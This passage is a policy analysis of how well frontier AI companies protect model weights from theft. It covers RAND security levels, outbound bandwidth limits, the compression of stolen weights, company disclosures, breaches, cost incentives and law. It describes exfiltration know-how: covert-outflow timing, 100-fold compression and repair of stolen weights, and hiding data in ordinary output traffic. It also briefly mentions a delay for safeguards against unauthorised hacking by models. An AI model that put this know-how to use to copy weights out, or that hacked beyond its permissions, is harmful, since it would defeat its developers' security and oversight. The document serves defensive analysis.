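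The SL5 draft asks chip makers for much more. Accelerators would control access to their own memory, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell relies partly on the computer's main processor for this. They would also detect tampering, and perhaps erase their secrets in response. A hacked computer might still make the accelerator run a series of permitted operations that together reveal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions to this but don't know whether either will work for training and research. They also don't know whether suitable chips will exist in time, since manufacturers must design these features into a chip years before selling it.

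A more radical option is a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the calculations itself and has no function that could output the weights. RAND proposed this in 2024 for models that serve customers and knew of no existing example. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still describe such a "secure weight module" as a proposal. Banks and certificate authorities already use similar devices for cryptographic keys, but a key is small enough to fit on one device. A large model needs many devices that exchange data quickly, and an attacker could target each connection between them. Gekker and colleagues mention a timeline of more than five years for SL5, which is hard to reconcile with the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

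### Limiting how fast data can leave

All the measures so far try to keep attackers away from the weights. If they fail, a limit on outbound bandwidth means that even an attacker with full control of the system needs a long time to get the file out. The limit works best in hardware, for instance as a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an attacker who has taken over the software can't raise it. Thiergart and colleagues make it the last line of defence around a weight enclave, but RAND's experts disagreed sharply about its value.

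Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple way to calculate what such a limit achieves. They consider an attacker who already has the unencrypted weights on a server and has to send them out over the network, mixed in with legitimate traffic. The theft takes

*T* = compressed size of the weights ÷ amount the attacker can covertly send per day

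and if the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any given day, the attacker finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*

The table shows the result for two values of *p*, assuming a 2 TB file and an attacker who can covertly send 1 GB a day.

| Compression | Size to send | Days needed | Success if *p* = 1% | Success if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 2,000 | about 0% | 14% |
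| 16-fold | 125 GB | 125 | 28% | 88% |
| 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 | 82% | 98% |

Stealing the uncompressed weights takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Compressing them 100-fold cuts this to under three weeks. The defender can offset compression by tightening the limit on covert outflow. If the attacker compresses the file 16-fold and the defender cuts the outflow to a sixteenth, the theft takes 2,000 days again. Raising the daily chance of detection, *p*, has nearly the same effect as slowing the outflow, because for small values of *p* the attacker's chance of finishing undetected depends on *p* multiplied by the number of days the theft takes, *T*.

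The table also shows how much the results depend on *p*, which nobody has measured. Brown and colleagues use 0.1%, assuming that attackers would adjust their activity to stay unnoticed. They keep *p* constant however much the attacker sends, which probably makes fast thefts look safer for the attacker than they are. The model also covers only the network, so an insider who carries a disk out avoids the limit entirely.

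### Whether a limit can be low enough

The draft standard sets no limit on outgoing data and leaves each organisation to calculate one from the size of its model. RAND's example limit for SL4 is 5% of the model's size a year, or 100 GB for a 2 TB model. An attacker who used the whole allowance would need 15 months to send out the model compressed 16-fold, but only 73 days if it were compressed 100-fold. The example limit for SL5 is a fixed 50 GB a month, which would cut those times to two and a half months and 12 days respectively. At SL5, however, several people have to review whatever leaves the isolated network.

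RAND foresaw part of this problem. It advises companies to assume that a thief will take a 4-bit version, and to treat the effective size of the weights as at most a tenth of the file's size in memory. With a tenfold allowance, the SL4 limit for the same model falls to 10 GB a year, and even the 100-fold version would take two years to steal.

For a model that serves the public, such a limit cannot cover the whole service. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. Those ordinary answers total about 3 TB a day, more than the entire 2 TB file. The attacker can use only a small part of this traffic. At the highest values Brown and colleagues consider plausible, that part is 0.6 GB a day for text, but about 31 GB a day if each user also receives one image.

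The type of output can matter more than compression. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. On their highest values, the weights would take about 6,000 days to extract through text answers, or 188 days if compressed 32-fold. Through images, with one per user, extraction would take 118 days uncompressed and about four days compressed. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and speech, so that only a small volume of text leaves the servers with the most valuable weights.

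A company that uses its model only internally can set a much lower limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's long working notes before an answer leaves the enclave, combining results, and placing systems that need a lot of data inside. This suits their intended user. The limit still works only while the weights are much larger than everything researchers need to take out, and Thiergart and colleagues say a company needs other controls if that stops being true.

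### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers commonly compress a model to about a quarter of its size, but they need the smaller version to work immediately. A thief can compress it much further, accepting a damaged copy and repairing it afterwards with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this idea on small open models.

Brown and colleagues got their best result with Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which they call 16-fold compression, although the ratio is just under 14. They then trained the compressed model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights given the same training scored about as well as guessing, so the compressed file preserved the original's knowledge.

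The results for the 7-billion-parameter version were weaker. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. At 3 bits, only a fivefold compression, it still lost five points, and the new method did no better than AQLM, an existing one. At 2.26 bits, the new method did only slightly better than AQLM. Brown and colleagues used only 50 million tokens to repair this model, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so more training might have closed some of the gap, though they didn't show that it would.

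The most alarming figure, 160-fold, has the least support. It comes from compressing Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights differed little from the originals on average, but that doesn't guarantee a useful model, and they did not repair this one or test whether it could still answer questions. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because larger models tended to compress with less error in their experiments.

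MMLU is also an easy test by current standards. A thief who wants a frontier model probably wants it for long programming or research tasks, in which small errors can accumulate over many steps. These experiments don't show how well those abilities would survive. The thief would also need a lot of computing power for the repair, though far less than for training a new model.

Finally, the 16-fold figure starts from 16 bits per parameter, so applying it to a file that is already compressed counts the same compression twice. If the 2 TB file is already a 4-bit version, shrinking it to one bit per parameter saves only a factor of four. The theft would then take 500 days, and at *p* = 1% the chance of success would be below 1%, compared with 28% in the table. The experiments make bandwidth limits seem less protective than they did in 2024, but they don't justify assuming that any thief can shrink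 any model 100-fold.

### Other defences against a slow theft

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another change was to rearrange the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer with little effort, but recovering the whole model this way seemed much harder.

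They prefer forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that record which server a copy came from and when. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. This was a mild test, since their own method for repairing a stolen model uses up to a billion tokens, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it helps a company find the leak and prove ownership if the stolen model turns up. That may never happen if an intelligence service keeps the model for its own use.

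Checking outputs could also help prevent theft. Brown and colleagues cite work by Rinberg and colleagues (2025) on inference verification, which tests whether the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. This leaves less room to hide stolen data in ordinary traffic. In the formula, it lowers the covert outflow without reducing service to customers, so it could help most where a strict bandwidth limit is impractical.

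### Can anyone protect a file in daily use?

Brundage argues that although information security is very hard in general, weights are a good target for protection because the files are large and almost nobody needs to read them directly, including most researchers at the company that made them. A company can therefore let many people use a model through narrow, well-understood channels while keeping the weights in something like a vault. Brundage expects that protecting most research secrets would cost too much because they leak so easily in conversation, but has not seen an argument that protecting weights is impossible.

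A sceptic could reply by asking whether anyone has ever kept a file that people use every day from a leading state that spent two years trying to get it. The known record is not encouraging. Brundage concedes that attackers need to succeed only once, and that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. The risk from repeated attempts also adds up over two years, and the members of a top-priority operation can learn from each failure.

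Brundage responds that very strong protection sometimes works. Nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, although governments keep the weapons ready for use. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, while a stolen warhead would be missing. A better comparison might be the design of the first atomic bomb, which Soviet spies obtained despite intense secrecy. The keys are a closer match because they are also data, but their owners can keep the most valuable ones offline and use them rarely, whereas weights have to be in the memory of many chips whenever the model runs. The main reason to think that weights could be easier to protect than other secrets is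 their large size, an advantage that neither keys nor bomb designs have.

Another objection is that a rival may not need to steal the weights if it can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage replies that distilled models have tended to fall short of the originals, and that some attackers will still want the weights. This seems right for the most capable models, but the benefit of protecting weights still depends partly on how good distillation becomes.

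The disagreement is partly about how much the strictest protection would slow research and how much money it would require. Brundage accepts that no company could tolerate a measure that halved its research speed but not its competitors', and wants to reserve the strictest protection for a few models. Governments and companies could also share the cost of developing that protection. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation, and more money would not resolve that doubt.

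Brundage's case is fairly strong for a model that a company runs at one isolated site for a few vetted staff. A low bandwidth limit is practical there, and the remaining attack routes mostly need an insider, a compromised supplier or physical access. The case is much weaker for a model that serves millions of people from rented data centres around the world. Protecting that model against the same attacker would probably require the sealed devices that nobody has built yet.

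## How well are model weights protected today?

No leading AI company appears to claim that it could stop a leading state's best operation. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledged that it did not meet the standard needed against states that attack with new chains of zero-days, and said that no other frontier developer met it either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post on ai.rud.is about the 186-page report, describes this kind of admission as more useful than the official risk ratings.

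It is harder to tell how well the companies could stop criminals, rivals and their own staff. Nearly all the public information comes from the companies, which have good reasons to hide details from thieves and commercial reasons to sound secure. How much a statement shows about current protection depends largely on whether it describes a measure already in use, a prototype or a plan.

### Which thieves Anthropic plans for

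Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's label for its protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The goal of ASL-3 security is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

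It covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic has changed its reason for excluding states from the attackers it aims to stop. The policy it quoted in 2025 left them out because testing should confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. This makes sense for weapons that a state can already build, but a state might also want the weights for espionage or its own AI industry. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic instead said that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

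ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is broader than it sounds. Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so a researcher who has never hacked anything may count as sophisticated. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop such insiders, so despite the similar names, a company could fully meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

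ASL-3 specifies two parts of a complete claim, the asset and the attackers. But it doesn't specify how long the defence should hold, and it indicates probability only with the words "highly" and "most".

### What Anthropic has in place

In 2025 Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and described a few of them. Anyone accessing the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Staff devices run only approved programs, which Anthropic says blocks "less sophisticated malware". Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviewers.

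Anthropic limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it called experimental. In May 2025 it described this limit as "preliminary" and expected that "over time" it would become strict enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, which implies that it was not yet strict enough. In its February 2026 description, Anthropic dropped the word "preliminary" and said that the limit makes a large theft slower and easier to detect. That description would fit a limit that stretches a theft from an hour to anywhere between a day and ten years.

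RAND gives example limits, but Anthropic gives no figure in either document, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Withholding the figure is reasonable because a thief who knew the limit could stay just below it, but an auditor could check it in confidence and publish a verdict.

Anthropic's roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, is clearer than most such documents about what exists and what doesn't. The table combines the roadmap with the earlier reports.

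| Status | Measure |
|---|---|
| Reported as in place | Limits on outbound data |
| Reported as in place | A second employee's approval for access to weights |
| Reported as in place | Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts |
| Reported as in place | Refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials |
| Reported as in place | Cryptographic signing of all internal token traffic |
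| Prototype | Isolated environments for testing how much extreme security slows work |
| Prototype | A check that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights |
| Goal | Running models in isolated environments "in the near future" |
| Goal, January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for insider threats |
| Goal, July 2027 | A "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list |

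The isolated environments are the closest measure here to the SL5 draft, but Anthropic says it did not focus on matching physical security. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production.

In 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the 5% in RAND's benchmark for SL3, though including "security-adjacent" roles may inflate the figure. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, and each exception may give a thief a way around the approval system.

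Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights presumably sit on those companies' machines too and need protection there. Anthropic says such partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but outsiders can't see how well each partner meets this requirement.

As of August 2026, Anthropic still listed ten main controls but had redacted caveats to six of them. According to ai.rud.is, it did not say which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell which controls have these limitations or what the limitations are.

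### What the other companies disclose

In June 2024, OpenAI reported that access to its stored model weights required approval from several people, and that its research network could send data only to approved internet addresses. Restricting addresses does not limit how much data can leave, so an attacker who could send data through an approved address would not necessarily face a bandwidth limit.

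xAI, which makes Grok, offered mostly an assurance. In its risk management framework of August 2025 it stated that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This names an attacker, which makes it better than "our weights are secure". But the claim is nearly as ambitious as SL3, and the company published much less than Anthropic did to support it.

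Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models with more dangerous capabilities. These recommendations are targets and don't show which level Google has reached. Microsoft's and Meta's frameworks of February 2025 likewise mostly describe protections the companies would apply to models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Meta has also published the weights of many of its Llama models, so attackers have no need to steal them.

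These documents date from 2024 and 2025, so the companies may well have changed their security since. The differences between them also reflect how much each company discloses as much as how well it protects its weights. Google has defended itself against capable states for many years and may be better protected than Anthropic, while publishing less about how it secures its weights.

### What outsiders estimate

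In the February talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) offered an "informed guess" that most AI labs were between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale. Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, had been one of two part-time members of Anthropic's security team, but he left the company in 2022 and was speaking as an outsider.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a similar estimate in *Security*, a talk published in May 2025. Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, though some seemed much lower and the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. Thiergart probably had better access than most outsiders through the task force, but didn't base the estimate on public data or say which labs were at each level.

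The two estimates barely differ, although they were made 15 months apart and companies were hiring quickly. Ladish reported that Anthropic's security team had grown from those two part-timers to a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double again. Each level may be so broad that a company can improve a lot without reaching the next one, or neither speaker may have had enough information to notice a change. Both speakers belong to a small community that relies on the same RAND report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate inspections would be.

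An estimate of "SL2 to SL3" implies that a typical lab could stop most lone professionals, but that a well-organised gang or a determined employee might succeed. Anthropic's account is compatible with this, since the company claims good protection against gangs but not against employees with access to the weights. Neither the estimate nor Anthropic's account is recent enough to establish how well any company protects its weights in late 2026.

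### Who has checked

A company's specific statement is better evidence than a general assurance because it can be proven false, but even a sincere one can be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic didn't apply its filters for dangerous biological requests to any traffic from its human feedback contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The gap covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. These filters don't protect weights, but the case shows that a company can believe for most of a year that an important safeguard is working where it isn't.

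Anthropic holds several security certificates from outside auditors, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Many ordinary software companies hold the same two. A certificate is good evidence that a company has a security programme and follows it, but the auditors don't try to steal model weights as an attacker with a million-dollar budget would.

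An audit of weight security would be more informative. Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed its early ASL-3 design and made important suggestions, but it doesn't say what they suggested or whether they considered the result sufficient. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but its review concerns the risks from automated AI research, not weight security. None of the six companies has a well-known published audit of its weight security, and the field has not agreed on how to conduct one. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in AI security.

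The most direct evidence would come from authorized attempts to steal the weights. The strength of that evidence depends on the testers' time, money and permitted methods. A test by two consultants who had three weeks and could not approach staff would reveal little about whether the company could stop an OC3 operation, which can last months and include bribery. A successful theft proves that the defenses have a hole. A team could fail because it missed one, but repeated failures by strong teams would be considerable evidence of good security.

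Anthropic says it regularly hires people to attack its systems, but the ASL-3 report gives no results. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had completed a goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". That work consisted of automated attempts to get past its biological weapons filters, so it did not test how well the weights are protected.

Gekker and colleagues report that their experts rated specifications for top-quality security testing as the second most cost-effective priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing, as the paper discloses. The recommendation still seems right, because without a common specification, different companies' claims to have passed can't be compared.

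### Leaks, insiders and break-ins

The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that developers had given to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an unreleased model from the French company Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version. Better protection of the developers' own servers would not have prevented either leak.

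Employees have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, the engineer in the Google case mentioned earlier, of economic espionage and of stealing secrets about AI chips and supercomputers. According to prosecutors, Ding copied material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and, over about a year, uploaded them to a personal account. This method would not work for terabytes of weights, but it went unnoticed for a long time at a company that, as Thiergart points out in *Security*, most people regard as a leader in security.

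Outside attackers have also broken into companies that matter to AI. In 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the login details of 71,000 Nvidia employees. Ladish notes that the group got in by deceiving people and needed no zero-days. In early 2023 an intruder read OpenAI employees' discussions of the company's technology on an internal forum, but reportedly did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. The public learned of that breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

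Several incidents in 2026 exposed information about AI models, or access to them, but not secret weights. In March, Curry (2026) reported in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* that documents about an unreleased Anthropic model had leaked. In April, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling firms had used a software flaw to get a key that let them send requests to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but did not let them copy it.

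Anthropic closed that route within a day of learning about it, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it learned from an outside tip. A fast response is of limited use until somebody notices the problem. However, the contractors worked through a supplier's systems, so the incident does not show that Anthropic would miss someone copying weights from its own servers.

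In November, an intruder got closer to the weights at Prime Intellect, a company that runs open models for customers. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, reports that the intruder replaced a model on the company's service with a copy that no longer refused dangerous requests. Both models were based on public weights, so there was nothing secret to steal. At a company with secret weights, an intruder with that much control might have been able to copy them.

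### Why no known theft proves little

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents above changes that. The companies' defences may explain this, but so could thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed, or a lack of serious attempts.

The record is most reassuring about criminals and activists. Lapsus$ boasted about its thefts, and a gang that wants a ransom has to tell the victim. If such a group had stolen a leading model's weights, there is a fair chance the public would have found out. A gang that quietly used the model itself would be harder to spot.

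The public record contains much less about attacks by states, which could keep a stolen model for their own use. Ladish argues that most state attacks are never detected, because most of the targets in leaked documents from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, do not appear in any public account of a breach. Some victims may instead have detected an attack and kept quiet, which would also leave it out of the public record. OpenAI, for example, knew about its 2023 breach for more than a year before the public did.

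States and their companies may also have had easier options than theft. They can download good open-weight models or train their own on the outputs of closed ones (distillation). US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based AI firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that can get much of what it wants this way has less reason to risk a break-in.

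That could change as developers make distillation harder. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing weights relatively more attractive. If few capable attackers have tried so far, the quiet years up to 2026 are poor evidence of how well the same defences would work against them. Counts of serious attempts that companies detected and stopped would help test this explanation, but companies rarely publish them.

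## Will AI companies and governments pay for stronger protection?

A company that wanted SL3 could buy or build most of it today, and engineers could probably develop much of what SL4 and SL5 still lack if somebody paid them to. But a company that protects its weights bears nearly all the cost and receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to buy less protection than the public would want. Promises and laws could correct this, but so far they have done little.

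### What stronger protection costs

Published figures for the cost of SL5 are rare. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company or AI division, and warned that the guess was not well calibrated. That would leave two-thirds of the budget for everything else, so a rival that had the same budget but spent almost nothing on security could spend about one and a half times as much on research and computing.

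AI has become much more expensive since Ladish made the guess in February 2024. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later. Some security costs don't rise with spending on computing. The hundred or so security staff that RAND suggests for SL4 would cost about $100 million a year at $1 million each, whether the company spends $2 billion or $20 billion on computing. Other costs do rise, because every new data centre needs its own tamper-resistant chips and shielded rooms. Ladish's guess of a third may therefore be too high for the largest companies today, but there seems to be no better published estimate.

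Lost time could cost more than staff or buildings. Under strict rules, researchers wait for someone to sign off on their code, for a colleague with access to the weights, or for a courier with a disk. Nobody has measured how much this slows research, but if the slowdown were 20%, for example, a company would do 9.6 months of work in a year and fall 2.4 months behind a rival without such rules. Anthropic acknowledges the general conflict in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which describes some of the company's safety and security goals as potentially "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

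### Who bears the harm from a theft

Companies have their own reasons to guard weights, since a stolen model could help a competitor, and news of the theft would embarrass the company and worry its customers. Ladish thinks these incentives might be enough for SL3, and for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5.

They fall short partly because a company whose model is stolen still has the model and can go on selling it. If a foreign intelligence service quietly uses the copy for hacking or weapons research, the company may lose almost nothing. The theft instead harms the people whose systems the service breaks into and governments that lose a military or technical advantage.

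A security measure can lose money for an AI company even when its total benefits exceed its price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5%, and that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The measure would save the company an average of $300 million (15% of $2 billion), which is less than its price, even though it would save the company and the public together $1.8 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of the public's losses, which could be near zero for an ordinary chatbot and far higher for a model that can design weapons. The example therefore shows that companies will tend to spend too little on security, but it can't be used to estimate the shortfall.

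A company's security spending does less for the public when other companies with equally good models are careless. Suppose a state tries to steal from two such companies and has a 60% chance of succeeding at the second, which is careless. If the first company cuts its own risk from 30% to 5%, the chance that the state gets at least one of the models falls from 72% to 62%. If the second company's risk were also 5%, the same improvement would cut the chance from about 34% to 10%, a reduction more than twice as large. These figures assume that the two attempts are independent and that either model would satisfy the thief. Other companies' carelessness is a weaker excuse for poor security at a company whose model is clearly the best, because nobody could steal an equivalent elsewhere.

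Some competition also encourages responsible practices. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, but he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real.

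This mechanism probably works better for visible practices than for weight security. A job candidate can see whether a company publishes risk reports, but can't see how fast data can leave its servers, and the company has good reasons not to say. A company that spends less on security than a competitor can still call its security excellent and keep the savings.

### What a stolen model is worth

The case for spending also depends on what a thief would gain. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in December 2026. Someone who steals the weights of one of those closed models therefore gets roughly a three-month advantage over someone who waits for a free download. If the theft takes three months, little of that advantage remains.

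Distillation is another alternative to a break-in. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reportedly used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

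The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. They say Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

A company might reasonably conclude that expensive security for its model weights is a poor investment. It could spend a third of its budget on protecting them while competitors copy much of the model's ability by training on its answers, which is called distillation, and a few months later anyone can download a similar model. Spending the money on detecting distillation might protect the company's lead better.

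One reply is that distilled models are worse than their benchmark scores suggest. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memorandum that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He has an interest in describing American models as superior, and if the copies were very poor, the gap would probably be longer than three months. But his second argument is plausible. If distillation helps keep the gap small, blocking it would widen the gap and make the weights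 more valuable to steal.

A stronger reply is that some models aren't public, and outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. Raschka's three-month figure comes from comparing downloadable models only with public ones. A company's best internal model may be well ahead of both, and theft would then be the most direct way to get it.

A lead can also become more valuable. Anthropic's policy discusses the possibility that automated research could double the pace of AI progress. A three-month lead would then represent as much progress as a six-month lead did before. If models also did most of the research, someone who stole the best model could use it to build the next one.

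Good open models weaken the case for stopping criminals from stealing weights more than the case for stopping states, although stopping states is more expensive. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can usually use a free one that is a few months old, but a criminal who wants a ransom would still need to steal the weights. A state that wants to match its rivals' best systems may care a great deal about being a few months behind.

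### What the companies have promised

A company's promise of better security is evidence of future spending mainly if breaking it would hurt the company. Anthropic's earlier policy included such a penalty. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

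Anthropic narrowed that commitment on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated its ASL-3 protections. It amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. This made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it, though a defender of the change could say that Anthropic was clarifying a standard it had written before it understood the problem.

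In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a policy that separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows version 3.4, which has been in force since July.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
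| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Replace the company's own researchers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and central records of AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on all insiders, including the chief executive |

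Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The example of the two companies supports part of this argument, because one company's precautions achieve less when another is careless. But the first company's spending still lowered the risk, so the example does not justify doing nothing. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations. These could help if each company is willing to invest but afraid to go first. However, the condition may be difficult to meet, because outsiders can currently verify very little about any developer's weight security.

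The security Anthropic recommends for models that can automate AI research is also weaker than its stated aim requires. Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not make any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by such states, but not their top-priority ones, and stealing a model that can automate AI research would obviously be a top priority.

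Anthropic sets out some of its own security plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". It intends to grade its progress publicly and to avoid lowering a goal merely because it missed it. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, and Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had done so. The launch is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to spend on security, but the research won't protect model weights until it produces something the company can use.

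The company also chooses what triggers stronger protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for new weapons and automated research, the two at which it recommends SL4. Thresholds need revision as people learn more about what models can do, but a company that can revise its own thresholds can also postpone the expense of the protection they trigger.

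Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly. In the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommended about SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, it noted that some protections do much less good if other developers don't adopt them. Both companies ask for the most security when a model can do AI research, which is also when strict rules would slow them down the most.

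The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security once a model's dangerous capabilities reach its "High" level. It describes types of controls, such as access management and supply chain checks, but doesn't set a RAND level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. All three companies, in different words, have made some of their safety measures depend on what their competitors do.

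A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than its promises are. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November 2026, and that Amodei said it could grow if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in a market where leads last months. But Anthropic wanted the time for safeguards against unauthorised hacking by its models, so the delay is only indirect evidence of what it might give up to protect their weights.

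### What the law requires

A law can require a company to publish a security plan, to follow that plan, or to reach a level of security set by someone else. Only the last requirement directly prevents a company from choosing weak protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so they normally wouldn't have to report a quiet theft by a spy agency.

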